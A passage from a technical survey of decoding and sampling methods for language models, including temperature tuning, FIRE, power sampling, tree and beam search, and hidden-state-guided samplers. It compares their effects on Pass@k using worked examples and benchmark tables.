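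The split does better only if P_E, the peak success rate per attempt, is more than twice P_C, the rate at the compromise temperature. With P_E = 0.003, P_C = 0.002 and k = 1,000, the split solves each question 78% of the time and the compromise 86%. The useful temperature ranges overlap so much that some compromise usually gives at least half the peak rate.

The value of k matters because it determines which questions most affect the score. At k = 1,000, the model nearly always solves a question with a 10% success rate and almost never solves one with a rate of one in a million, whatever the temperature. By Orly and colleagues' measure, the questions that matter most at this k have success rates between about 1 in 320 and 1 in 6,000. This also makes tuning less sensitive to the choice of test set. When Orly and colleagues chose temperatures on test sets with a moderately distorted mix of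 difficulties, 99% of those choices reduced performance on the original set by less than 10%.

Papagiannis and colleagues prove that, under their constraints, the best temperature doesn't fall as k grows, once success is likely. But this result depends on their constraints requiring more variety at larger k. If the constraints stay fixed as k grows, the best sampler for a given prompt is the same at every k, because Pass@k always rises with the chance that one attempt succeeds.

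The sensible default for an evaluator is therefore to tune one temperature on similar problems at the intended number of attempts. Spreading attempts evenly over several temperatures is a reasonable hedge when tuning would take too much compute. Wu and colleagues did not tune their baseline of T = 0.6 for 1,024 attempts, and judging by their numbers, Qwen3-4B solved two more AIME 2025 problems at T = 0.7.

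### A very high temperature for the first token only

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) introduce a method called FIRE in *Flaming-hot Initiation with Regular Execution Sampling for Large Language Models*. FIRE samples the first token of the answer at a temperature of 30 and the rest normally. At that temperature, odds of 50,000 to 1 between two tokens become about 1.4 to 1, so the choice is close to uniform. A top-k limit restricts that choice to the 16 or 32 most likely tokens.

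The first token can be random because it is rarely part of the mathematics. With the same randomness in the middle of a sum, FIRE could easily write 4 or 5 after "1+2=". Both methods in the table use a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 16. The larger number of attempts is 40 for MATH and 10 for MBPP.

| Model and test | One attempt, regular | One attempt, FIRE | Many attempts, regular | Many attempts, FIRE |
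|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B, MATH | 35.3 | 38.7 | 76.6 | 78.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, MATH | 50.8 | 48.3 | 76.2 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MATH | 14.7 | 15.1 | 49.2 | 51.5 |
| Qwen2-7B, MBPP | 61.2 | 50.6 | 82.8 | 86.6 |

On MBPP, FIRE scored more than ten points lower with one attempt but almost four points higher with ten, as a more varied sampler should. The gains on MATH are small, but its test set has 5,000 problems, so Qwen2's 2.3-point gain is about 113 problems.

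Some of this gain may come from undoing truncation. The regular runs used top-p, which nearly always removes the kind of unlikely first token that Kim and No found could still lead to correct answers. A comparison with plain sampling would separate this effect from that of varying the temperature.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues also tried placing the high-temperature token later, after an opening that was still on a correct path. With ten attempts, the gain was 3.6 points at the start of the answer, 0.6 at the second sentence and 1.2 at the third. It was 2.5 points when they applied FIRE where the original attempt had started to go wrong, but an evaluator would need a way to find that place.

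On newer models, Zeng and colleagues found that FIRE helped on AIME and hurt on LiveCodeBench. For Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024, FIRE's Pass@64 was 73.3% whether the initial temperature was 10, 30 or 50, meaning it solved one more problem than plain sampling.

### Temperatures that change by problem, plan or step

A model can also write a plan before the answer, with a separate temperature for each. *Intent Factored Generation (2025)* searched for the best pair of temperatures on MATH and found that the plan's was higher for every model size and number of attempts. Using the same temperature for both lowered Pass@5 and Pass@10 on LiveCodeBench. The LiveCodeBench search didn't try plan temperatures below the answer's, so the results don't show whether the plan's should be higher there too.

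*ReSET (2026)* adjusts the temperature for each reasoning step using the average entropy of that step's tokens. In one trace, this average was 0.3 at step 45 and 0.9 at step 70. Even routine symbols can have high entropy inside an uncertain step, so a rule that raises the temperature for every high-entropy token will sometimes randomise a symbol that should be fixed.

Papagiannis and colleagues built a decoder that intervenes only at uncertain tokens. It explores short continuations, estimates which are likely to succeed, and picks a temperature accordingly. It had the best Pass@k in 16 of 18 comparisons across three models on HumanEval and MBPP.

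In *Learning Adaptive LLM Decoding*, Su, Ye and colleagues (2026) train a small network to choose the sampling settings and leave the language model unchanged. One version picks a single configuration for each problem, taking the number of attempts into account. It gained 2–3% over the best fixed configuration at up to eight attempts, and beat an even mixture of the configurations it could choose from. Another version picks a temperature at every token and raised Pass@1 on MATH by up to 10.2% under a fixed token limit. Because the network learns from verified successes, it gets little signal from problems the model almost never solves, which are the ones that determine Pass@k at a thousand attempts.

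## Sampling whole solutions and searching the tree of continuations

At any temperature, the sampler picks each token without regard to what the model would write after it. Some methods account for later tokens: they either weight complete solutions by their total probability or choose which branches to explore in the tree of possible continuations.

### Raising the probability of a whole solution to a power

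Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose drawing complete solutions from what they call the power distribution:

π(x) = P(x)^α / Σ P(x′)^α

Here P(x) is the probability of a complete text under plain sampling, the sum runs over all possible texts, and α is greater than 1. The experiments mostly use α = 4, so a solution twice as probable as another gets 16 times its weight. The method is based on the view that reinforcement learning mainly concentrates probability on solutions that are already likely under the base model. If that is right, sharpening the base model's distribution at test time should give similar gains without training.

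*Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives a short proof that sampling at temperature 1/α differs from sampling from the power distribution, although both raise each token's probability to the power α. Temperature sampling rescales at every step, so it divides P(x)^α by a product of step totals that varies from trace to trace, while the power distribution divides it by the same number for every trace. Top-k also rescales at every step, so it differs from rescaling whole traces in the same way.

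*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with a model that has to add 2 and 2. The model has a 0.4 probability of starting by planning and a 0.6 probability of starting by guessing. It answers 4 with probability 0.95 after planning and 0.55 after guessing, and otherwise it answers 5.

| Solution | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.25 | Power distribution, α = 4 |
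|---|---|---|---|
| Plan, answer 4 | 0.380 | 0.165 | 0.548 |
| Plan, answer 5 | 0.020 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Guess, answer 4 | 0.330 | 0.577 | 0.312 |
| Guess, answer 5 | 0.270 | 0.258 | 0.140 |
| Total for the right answer | 0.710 | 0.742 | 0.860 |

At the low temperature, the first choice depends only on 0.4 against 0.6, so the model guesses 84% of the time. Under the power distribution, the weight of a token also depends on what follows it:

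weight of token i = p_i^α × ζ_i

where ζ_i is the sum, over all continuations after token i, of each continuation's probability raised to the power α. For planning, ζ is about 0.81, because one answer has nearly all the probability. For guessing it is about 0.13. The weights are then 0.0256 × 0.81 for planning and 0.1296 × 0.13 for guessing, and planning comes out ahead.

But ζ measures how concentrated the continuations are, and the model can be concentrated on a wrong answer or spread over many versions of a right one. Suppose the model could word its calculation in ten equally likely ways. The planned solution would be right just as often, but each wording would have a tenth of the probability, so the total weight of planning in the power distribution would fall by a factor of 1,000. The model would then plan in about 0.1% of samples from the power distribution, but still in 16.5% of samples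 at temperature 0.25. Karan and Du prove that power sampling favours tokens with a few highly probable continuations over tokens with many improbable ones. They regard this as an advantage for reasoning, which it is when the probable continuations are correct.

The power distribution has the same support as plain sampling, since P(x)^α is positive whenever P(x) is, but it makes rare solutions far rarer. If one trace is 1,000 times less probable than another under plain sampling, it is 10^12 times less probable at α = 4.

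### Revising a draft with Metropolis–Hastings

Nobody can add up P(x′)^α over all possible texts. Karan and Du avoid the problem with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard technique that needs only the ratio of two probabilities, in which the unknown total cancels out. Their version works as follows:

1. Extend the text by a block of 192 tokens, sampled at temperature 1/α.
2. Pick a random position anywhere in the text so far and regenerate everything after it, at the same temperature.
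3. Replace the old version with the new one with probability min(1, R), where R = [P(new)^α × q(old)] / [P(old)^α × q(new)], and q is the probability of producing that version by regenerating from the chosen position.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten times, then go back to step 1 for the next block.

The q terms correct for the temperature sampler proposing some solutions more often than others. Suppose the current text in the toy example is "guess, answer 4", and regenerating from the start produces "plan, answer 4". Then R = (0.38/0.33)^4 × (0.577/0.165), or about 6.1, so the algorithm always accepts the change. It accepts the reverse change only 16% of the time. If it ran long enough, it would visit each solution in proportion to its probability under the power distribution.

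Karan and Du estimate that this regeneration multiplies the number of generated tokens by N × T / (4B), where N is the number of revisions per block, T the length of the answer and B the block size. For their average MATH500 answer of 679 tokens, this gives 8.84. The formula leaves out a smaller term, and adding up the four blocks of such an answer one at a time gives about 13. The multiplier grows with length. With the same settings, a trace of 12,300 tokens, the average that Tan and colleagues measured for a small Qwen3 reasoning model, would require generating more than 160 times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

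### Results against reinforcement learning

Karan and Du compared power sampling with versions of the same models trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. The table gives single-attempt accuracy as a percentage.

| Model and test | Plain | Temperature 0.25 | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH500 | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 | 78.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 51.2 | 57.3 | 53.7 |
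| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 | 74.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9 | 52.4 | 62.2 | 56.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 | 35.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, MATH500 | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 | 40.6 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, HumanEval | 21.3 | 58.5 | 73.2 | 13.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GPQA | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling comes close to GRPO on mathematics for the Qwen models and beats it on programming, which the GRPO training didn't cover. Its 60-point lead on HumanEval with Phi-3.5-mini means little, because GRPO barely improved that model's mathematics and made its programming worse. Lowering the temperature alone accounts for much of the gain over plain sampling, including 19 of the 25 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500. Power sampling scores between 1.5 and 14.7 points higher than low-temperature sampling.

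Karan and Du also plotted Pass@k for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On MATH500, GRPO's curve flattened early, while power sampling stayed above both GRPO and the base model until it met the base model's curve at large k. Power sampling therefore reached the base model's large-k level with fewer attempts, but there was little sign that it went higher. The curves count each power sample as one attempt, though it takes about as much compute as ten ordinary samples, and they don't include low-temperature sampling. They don't show whether one power sample finds more solutions than ten ordinary samples, which an evaluator with a verifier would want to know.

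### Faster versions, and a doubt about all of them

Ji and colleagues replace the repeated revisions with a direct estimate of ζ. At each step they take the eight most probable candidates and generate eight short continuations from each. They raise each continuation's probability to the power α − 1 and average the results for each candidate. Dividing one noisy average by a sum of others introduces a bias, which they correct with the jackknife, recomputing the result with each continuation left out in turn. In practice they work on blocks of tokens instead of single tokens.

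With Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH500, this cut the time per problem from 2.5 minutes to 0.22. Accuracy held up or improved. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.8% on MATH500, compared with 70.6% using Metropolis–Hastings, and 75.6% on HumanEval, compared with 62.2%. But on MATH500 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a majority vote over 16 attempts scored 78.9%, ahead of both power samplers and slightly ahead of GRPO. On a DeepSeek model already trained with GRPO, the faster sampler added only one point on MATH500 and about three on GPQA, as one would expect if the training had already done most of the sharpening.

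This version narrows the support by considering only eight candidates, so it acts as top-k with k = 8, a stricter limit than the usual 20 or 40. On MATH500, its Pass@k was higher than the base model's with up to four attempts and about the same with eight to 16, the largest number tested. Over eight attempts per problem, 62.5% of its answers were duplicates, compared with 58.3% for low-temperature sampling and 83.3% for the GRPO model.

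*Power-SMC* (2026) generates candidates in parallel, weights each one to correct for the difference between the sampler and the power distribution, and occasionally replaces low-weight candidates with copies of high-weight ones.

Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that none of these methods samples from the power distribution at a realistic budget. They found that the probability ratio in Metropolis–Hastings outweighs the correction term as α grows, so the algorithm mostly accepts more probable proposals and then gets stuck. The averages in Ji and colleagues' method have a related problem. If one continuation's log-probability is 20 higher than another's, raising both probabilities to the power 3 makes the first about 10^26 times larger, and the average depends on that continuation alone. In Power-SMC with 64 candidates,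 the weights became so uneven that within 64 tokens only about eight candidates effectively counted. By the end, all the candidates descended from six distinct beginnings, so an evaluator couldn't treat the 64 results as independent attempts.

As a check, Talwar and colleagues ran several low-temperature attempts in parallel and periodically replaced the less probable ones with copies of the more probable ones. This simple search recovered most of Power-SMC's gains. They then trained a model to imitate the power distribution, using the base model's log-probability as the reward. The trained model matched that distribution much more closely than the samplers did, but its gains over low temperature were noisy and appeared only on tasks where the base model was already fairly good. If power sampling worked because of its target distribution, the trained model should have done better.

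However, a modest amount of this training did raise pass@k. Talwar and colleagues take this as a sign that sharpening can bring out ability the base model already has, rather than only narrowing its output. With a realistic number of attempts, pass@k can rise without any change in support, because a solution that was too rare to turn up can become common enough to find.

### When more probable answers are correct

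All of these methods assume that more probable solutions are more often right. Zenn and Geiping derive exactly how the assumption enters. If s is the chance that a solution drawn from the power distribution is correct, then

ds/dα = Cov(correct, log P(x))

where the covariance is taken over solutions to one problem, drawn from the power distribution at the current α. Raising α therefore helps on a problem only if the correct solutions to *that problem* tend to be more probable than the wrong ones.

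They found that this often isn't so. Across different problems in a test set, answers with a higher log-probability were more often correct, especially on MATH500, though base models showed the opposite on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows formatting instructions. But this correlation arises mostly because a model gives its answers higher probability on problems it can solve. When they compared 32 answers to the same problem, the correlation was as often negative as positive, and it was positive on average only on MATH500. Even with its best settings, no method in their comparison reliably beat sampling at temperature 0.25 across all the tests.

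MATH500 is also where much of the evidence for power sampling comes from, so those results may flatter it.

The correlation within a problem tended to be higher when the model solved the problem more often. Power sampling is therefore less likely to improve Pass@k at large k, which depends on problems the model rarely solves. Suppose a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, and each correct trace is a tenth as probable as each wrong one. Power sampling with α = 4 lowers the success rate to about one in a million. If the correct traces are instead ten times as probable as the wrong ones but far fewer, it raises the success rate to about one half. An evaluator can't tell in advance which case applies to an unsolved problem, so power sampling makes more sense alongside plain sampling than in place of it.

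Zenn and Geiping limited answers to 3,072 tokens and ran the Qwen3 models without thinking mode in their main experiments. Longer reasoning traces could behave differently.

### Listing distinct solutions in order

Independent attempts can repeat each other, which Li and colleagues avoid with Distinct Leaf Enumeration, the tree search mentioned earlier. It begins with a greedy trace, which takes the most probable token at every step, and records every other token the truncation rule would have kept along the way. It then branches at the unexplored token with the highest path probability, which is the product of the truncated probabilities from the start of the text up to and including that token. It continues greedily from there to the end, then repeats the process.

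Suppose a truncation rule leaves two tokens at each of two steps. At the first step, A has probability 0.7 and B has 0.3. After A, C has probability 0.8 and D has 0.2. After B, E has probability 0.6 and F has 0.4.

| Attempt | Starts from | Complete text | Probability | Unexplored branches afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | the beginning | A C | 0.56 | B (0.30), A D (0.14) |
| 2 | B | B E | 0.18 | A D (0.14), B F (0.12) |
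| 3 | A D | A D | 0.14 | B F (0.12) |
| 4 | B F | B F | 0.12 | none |

The search covers the whole tree in four attempts. Four random samples from the same distribution would find 2.4 of the four texts on average, and would include B F 40% of the time. If B F is the only correct solution, the search is certain to find it within four attempts. With only two attempts, random sampling is better, since it has a 23% chance of finding B F and the search has none.

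Real trees are far too large to search completely, so the order in which branches are explored matters. Each new branch adds one token that greedy decoding would not have chosen, so the first eight texts contain at most seven such tokens each. In ordinary sampled traces, Ko and colleagues found that 2.5–4.8% of all tokens were not the model's top choice, or at least 25 in a trace of 1,000 tokens. A solution that needs a long run of second choices may therefore be out of reach of this search on any realistic compute budget, even if it is within the support.

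The table compares the search with random sampling on HumanEval, using min-p at 0.1 for both.

| Model | Pass@2, sampling | Pass@2, search | Pass@8, sampling | Pass@8, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 32.9 | 38.4 | 46.3 | 53.1 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 37.2 | 42.1 | 54.9 | 59.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 51.8 | 59.2 | 76.8 | 76.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.4 | 79.9 | 83.4 | 86.6 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 76.2 | 76.8 | 85.4 | 89.0 |

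With eight attempts per problem, the search solves 11 more of the 164 problems than sampling does for the smallest model. The search has the same support as the sampler it replaces, so none of that gain can come from the tail. Avoiding repetition must explain some of it, but probably not all, because only 11–17% of the tokens in sampled programs repeated the beginning of an earlier attempt under a different truncation rule. The search also finishes every branch greedily, which resembles sampling at a very low temperature, and lower temperatures help this model even without the search. When plain sampling uses a temperature of 0.6, the search's lead falls to eight problems.

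The gains mostly disappear in the two largest models. With top-k and nucleus truncation, switching from sampling to search changed Pass@8 by between −1.2 and +0.6 points. Search gained more with min-p, but min-p sampling did unusually badly on these models at eight attempts, and min-p search solved only one more problem than plain sampling on each model.

How well the search works depends heavily on where it branches. Li and colleagues tried a version that always explores the deepest fork first, and so changes the end of a program before the beginning. With the smallest model and epsilon sampling, it solved 31.1% of the problems with two attempts and 31.7% with eight, a difference of one problem. The standard version reached 52.4%. Evidently, changing a late token seldom corrects a wrong program.

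Branching also saves computation because the software can reuse its work on everything before the fork. This makes the search attractive when the compute budget is small. But Li and colleagues warn that covering more of the probability mass may not help when correct answers are among the less probable outputs.

### Beam search, and a case where it worked

Beam search extends a handful of the most probable partial texts, called beams. With an unlimited number of beams, it would find the most probable complete text. Zenn and Geiping, summarising earlier work, report that in practice it tends to produce repetitive text, gets worse as the number of beams grows, and returns texts very similar to each other.

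In Li and colleagues' tests, beam search gained less from extra attempts than sampling did, apparently because it finds a good first answer and then mostly variations on it. On HumanEval with the half-billion-parameter Qwen model, beam search solved 31.1% of the problems with two beams, 29.9% with four and 32.9% with eight. The score can fall with more beams because the texts found with four don't have to include those found with two. Sampling at temperature 0.6 rose from 31.1% with two attempts to 48.2% with eight. On GSM8K, beam search was ahead of sampling at the same temperature with two attempts (35.1% against 29.6%) but behind with eight (36.9% against 41.3%).

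Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) report a counterexample in *Reactivating Test-Time Scaling for Plane Geometry Problem Solving*. They trained Qwen3-VL-8B to solve geometry problems from diagrams. On a test of 1,000 problems, a majority vote over 40 beam-search candidates scored 76.7%, compared with 73.1% for a vote over 40 random samples.

The training probably explains why the beams differed. Kang and colleagues taught the model to write each solution in four formats: a short symbolic program or a Python script, each with or without an explanation in words. Running the program gives the answer. Among the top four candidates from beam search, 77% were Python scripts. Among all 40, more than 85% contained written explanations. The random samples had nearly the same mix of formats however many were drawn, and they more often agreed on a single answer. A model trained only on the symbolic programs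 gained little from extra attempts, and sometimes got worse.

Truncation may also have contributed. The random samples used top-p at 0.9 and a temperature of 0.9, while Kang and colleagues list no such cutoff for beam search. If the token that begins a worded explanation had a probability of 5%, top-p could remove it, but a search with 40 beams could easily keep it. Beam search can therefore return texts outside a truncated sampler's support, though it returns only a small, fixed set. A run with plain sampling would show how much of the 3.6-point difference came from the search. The scores measure voting accuracy, so the effect on Pass@k could be larger or smaller.

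### Branching where the model is uncertain

Beam search spends the same effort on every token, including those about which the model has no doubt. Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, vary the number of branches with the entropy H of the next-token distribution:

branches = max(1, ⌊B_max × H / ln V⌋)

where V is the size of the vocabulary and B_max, normally 5, is the most branches allowed. The brackets mean rounding down. Their method, EDEN, returns the single most probable text it finds, after adjusting for length.

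Taken literally, the formula would hardly ever produce a second branch. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, ln V is about 11.8, so a second branch requires an entropy of 4.7, the entropy of a uniform distribution over 110 tokens. A typical fork in a reasoning trace has an entropy nearer 1. The reported amount of searching is much higher than the literal formula would produce, so the experiments probably measured entropy relative to a smaller set of tokens, which the method allows.

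The table shows single-answer accuracy for Llama-3.2-3B, with answers limited to 400 tokens. The number of branches explored per problem is in brackets. SciBench is a set of university-level science problems.

| Test | Greedy | Top-p 0.9 | Beam search, 3 beams | EDEN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 73.5 | 73.5 | 81.5 (1,200) | 80.5 (598) |
| MATH500 | 27.4 | 27.4 | 29.2 (1,200) | 32.8 (840) |
| HumanEval | 27.0 | 27.0 | 28.8 (1,200) | 31.3 (965) |
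| SciBench | 4.9 | 4.8 | 6.9 (1,200) | 7.4 (1,018) |

EDEN did about as well as beam search while using 15–50% fewer branches. The differences in accuracy are all within the margins of error, about four points on MATH500 and seven on HumanEval. Evans and colleagues also prove that, under certain assumptions, branching more at uncertain steps beats any fixed number of branches. Their proof is about finding more probable text, which Zenn and Geiping's results show is only loosely tied to finding correct text.

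*Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to power sampling. Metropolis–Hastings normally picks the position for each revision at random, so much of its computation goes to stretches where regeneration would produce the same text. The paper's version skips those stretches and concentrates on high-entropy steps, where it considers several alternatives at once.

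EDEN uses the existing support more efficiently but doesn't widen it. It explores only the top few tokens at each step, and just one where the model is confident. Zhao and colleagues found that the choice of token matters about as much at a fairly confident step as at a fairly uncertain one. If the top token has a probability of 95% and the alternative has 5%, the entropy is only 0.2. EDEN would explore a single branch at that step and never try the alternative, which top-p at 0.95 would also remove.

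## Decoding guided by internal states or by the other samples

The samplers and search methods above rely on the model's final next-token probabilities. Other methods also use information that those probabilities leave out, either from the model's intermediate calculations or from other attempts at the same problem.

### Reading out the layers before the last

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds its output to a vector called the hidden state, and an output head turns the last layer's hidden state into logits. Because each layer only adds to the existing state, the same head also gives usable results for the layers just before the last. Tan and colleagues applied the head at every layer of several reasoning models. In most of them, entropy was high in the middle layers and fell sharply in the last few.

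Their method, Latent Exploration Decoding (LED), uses some of this earlier uncertainty while the model is writing its reasoning trace. At each step, LED does the following:

1. Find the eight most probable tokens in the final layer.
2. Apply the output head to each of the last eight layers, and keep only the probabilities of those eight tokens.
3. Add the layers' probabilities together, starting from the final layer and including one more layer each time. Rescale each running total to sum to one, which gives eight mixtures.
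4. Choose the mixture with the highest entropy.
5. Draw the token from that mixture with probability 1 − p_max, where p_max is the top token's probability in the final layer. Otherwise, draw from the final layer as usual.

The table works through a smaller case, with three tokens and three layers.

| | A | B | C | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0.38 |
| One layer earlier | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | |
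| Two layers earlier | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | |
| Final layer plus one, rescaled | 0.72 | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| All three layers, rescaled | 0.64 | 0.29 | 0.08 | 0.84 |

LED chooses the last mixture but draws from it only 10% of the time, so B's overall probability rises from 8% to about 10%. In general, the combined probability of all tokens below the top one can at most double. A single rare token can gain much more if the earlier layers favour it.

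LED still chooses from a truncated set, the eight most likely tokens, whereas the usual top-k allows 20. It doesn't use top-p, so at a confident step it can choose tokens that top-p at 0.95 would remove. That alone doesn't explain its results, because ordinary sampling with the same truncation gained almost nothing. When Tan and colleagues let the earlier layers contribute any token in the vocabulary, most outputs looped until they reached the length limit. Much of the uncertainty in those layers is probably unfinished calculation, and the final layer's ranking is needed to filter it.

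In one AIME 2025 problem, the final layer strongly favoured the word "actually", while the chosen mixture slightly favoured "wait". After "wait", the model re-examined the problem and found that remainders modulo 25 were the key. Without LED, it listed cases until it ran out of space. But "wait" was already among the eight likeliest tokens, so ordinary sampling could have produced it too.

### How much LED gains

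Across five models and six benchmarks, LED raised Pass@1 by an average of 0.61 points and Pass@16 by 1.03 points.

| Model | Pass@1, ordinary | Pass@1, LED | Pass@16, ordinary | Pass@16, LED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 78.2 | 79.3 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 70.2 | 70.8 | 86.2 | 86.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 83.7 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 92.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distillation, 8B | 51.1 | 51.7 | 77.4 | 80.0 |
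| QwQ-32B | 77.7 | 78.1 | 90.1 | 89.9 |

The Pass@1 gain is small, but it appears in all five models, and each score averages 16 runs. The Pass@16 gain is much less certain, because about two thirds of the 1.03-point average comes from one model on one benchmark. On AIME 2025, the DeepSeek model solved 15 of the 30 problems with ordinary sampling and 21 with LED. Two competing methods solved 18 and 19, so ordinary sampling may have scored low by chance.

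Another part of the gain comes from GPQA, where the 30-billion-parameter model solved about 11 more of the 198 questions. More varied guesses could explain this, since 16 random guesses among four options would include the right answer 99% of the time.

With LED, the recent reasoning models' accuracy rose with temperature instead of staying flat or falling. One variant, which normalises the earlier hidden states before reading them out, may suit an evaluator better than the default. It lowered Qwen3-4B-Thinking's Pass@1 to 78.0 but raised its Pass@16 to 90.7, the highest of any version tested.

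Tan and colleagues also used LED to generate attempts during GRPO training. The resulting model scored 43.1% under ordinary sampling, compared with 42.0% for a model trained the usual way. That difference is within the margin of error for a test of about 750 problems.

### A small network that learns what is familiar

Zeng and colleagues' Exploratory Sampling (ESamp) also reads hidden states. While the model is generating, ESamp trains a small network to predict the last layer's hidden state from the first layer's. The network makes larger errors on patterns unlike those it has already seen, so its error serves as a measure of novelty.

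The sampling rule comes from balancing novelty against staying close to the model. Let p_i be the model's probability for token i, π_i the new probability, r_i a reward for novelty, and b the strength of exploration. The goal is to maximise

Σ π_i r_i − (1/b) × Σ π_i ln(π_i / p_i)

where the second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the model's distribution. Setting the derivative to zero, while keeping the probabilities summing to one, gives

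ln π_i = ln p_i + b × r_i + constant

Zeng and colleagues pass the predicted hidden state through the model's own output head to get a second set of probabilities, q_i, and define the reward as r_i = ln p_i − ln q_i. A token earns a high reward if the model rates it higher than the small network expected. Substituting this gives

π_i ∝ p_i^(1+b) / q_i^b

Log-probabilities and logits differ only by a constant, so the same rule in logits is

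new logit = (1 + b) × model's logit − b × predicted logit

Suppose the model gives token A a probability of 0.8 and token B 0.2, and b is 0.25, the value in the main experiments.

| Small network's prediction for A and B | B's new probability |
|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.234 |
| 0.8 and 0.2 | 0.200 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.150 |

If the network gives A a higher probability than the model does, B becomes more likely. A perfect prediction leaves the model's distribution unchanged. In the last row, the network has learned nothing and gives every token the same probability. The rule then raises every probability to the power 1.25, which is the same as lowering the temperature to 0.8.

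Some of ESamp's benefit could therefore come from a lower effective temperature, since the plain-sampling baseline used a temperature of 1. The results show signs of this. ESamp's stories had the lowest perplexity of any method, meaning their wording was the most predictable to another language model. On LiveCodeBench, GPT-OSS-20B's single-attempt accuracy rose from 52.2% to 61.5%, which is surprising for a method intended to explore. When Zeng and colleagues replaced the error with random numbers of the same size, the gains disappeared, so the direction of the error matters. But random numbers don't sharpen a distribution, so this control can't rule out a temperature effect. Comparing ESamp with plain sampling at a temperature of 0.8 would test for one.

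### How parallel attempts move apart

All the attempts at a problem train the same small network. After one attempt has followed a line of reasoning, the network predicts that line well, so the method pushes later attempts only towards tokens that lead somewhere unfamiliar. In story writing, parallel outputs kept growing less similar as they got longer, while with other methods the similarity levelled off.

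Zeng and colleagues illustrate this with a problem about a nine-kilometre walk and a coffee stop of unknown length. In all 16 plain samples, a Qwen2.5 model subtracted one equation from the other and solved the same quadratic for the walking speed. With ESamp, it solved for the length of the coffee stop first in some attempts, and in one it guessed plausible lengths and checked them. Another language model compared the two sets without being told which method had produced each.

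Sharing one network across different problems can cause interference. With a separate network for each AIME 2024 problem, Pass@16 was 70.0%, compared with 64.7% for a single shared network.

ESamp's rule never turns a positive probability into zero, so it keeps every token possible. However, the faster public version can apply the rule only to tokens that have survived the sampler's truncation. Used that way, it can't restore a solution that truncation has removed.

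### Whether ESamp solves more problems

For Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2025, Pass@16 was 31.7% with ESamp and 30.3% with plain sampling, a difference of less than half a problem. The ESamp score also depends on b, and was 26.7% at b = 0.1 and 23.8% at b = 0.5. Since b = 0 is plain sampling, the score falls, rises and falls again as b increases. A real effect of b would probably be smoother, which suggests that differences of a few points on this test are mostly noise.

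The strongest evidence comes from three repeated runs with Qwen3-8B.

| Attempts, k | AIME 2024, plain | AIME 2024, ESamp | AIME 2025, plain | AIME 2025, ESamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.2 | 61.8 | 51.4 | 46.2 |
| 16 | 66.6 | 68.5 | 53.6 | 53.6 |
| 32 | 69.4 | 74.6 | 56.0 | 61.3 |
| 64 | 70.0 | 80.0 | 58.9 | 67.8 |

At 64 attempts, ESamp solves about three more problems than plain sampling on each test. The standard deviations between runs were at most one problem, so chance variation is an unlikely explanation. Lucky guessing is also unlikely to explain the gain, because random answers to the problems that plain sampling left unsolved would be right on fewer than one per test. On AIME 2025, ESamp was behind at eight attempts and ahead at 32, as expected from a method that gives up some accuracy for variety. Still, the total gain is about six problems out of 60, and Zeng and colleagues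 had also used AIME while developing the method.

They report a much larger gain for GPT-OSS-20B, where eight attempts with ESamp roughly matched what the baselines reached with 64. This figure needs care because ESamp's attempts aren't independent. If the Pass@8 estimate came from a set of 64 attempts, the small network had learned from all 64, and an evaluator who ran only eight would give the network much less to learn from. The paper's Pass@8 scores don't correspond to whole numbers of problems solved, so they probably come from sets of more than eight attempts.

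The experiments also provide little evidence about long reasoning, because Qwen3-8B ran with thinking mode off and mathematics answers were limited to 8,192 tokens. That limit is about two thirds of the average length a small Qwen3 reasoning model used in Tan and colleagues' tests.

### Penalising what earlier attempts wrote

Shi and Pan (2026), in *Diverse Text Decoding via Iterative Reweighting*, use the same formula with a different q. Their method, OverRIDE, gives each attempt after the first a guide, which is the model's output head plus a small trainable correction. The guide learns to predict the tokens that earlier attempts chose. OverRIDE then samples from

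π_i ∝ p_i × (p_i / q_i)^λ

where q_i is the guide's probability and λ sets the strength of the penalty. In the parallel version, each guide learns token by token from the attempt just before it.

Reweighting can bring back tokens that truncation would have removed. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.96 and B 0.04. On the first attempt, top-p at 0.95 keeps only A. If the guide has since learned to give A 0.99 and B 0.01, then with λ = 0.8 the new probabilities are 0.885 and 0.115, and top-p keeps both. This works only if the sampler reweights before it truncates. With greedy decoding, too, reweighting has no effect unless it comes first.

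OverRIDE's gains are fairly consistent but small on mathematics. The table shows Pass@10 for Qwen2.5-7B.

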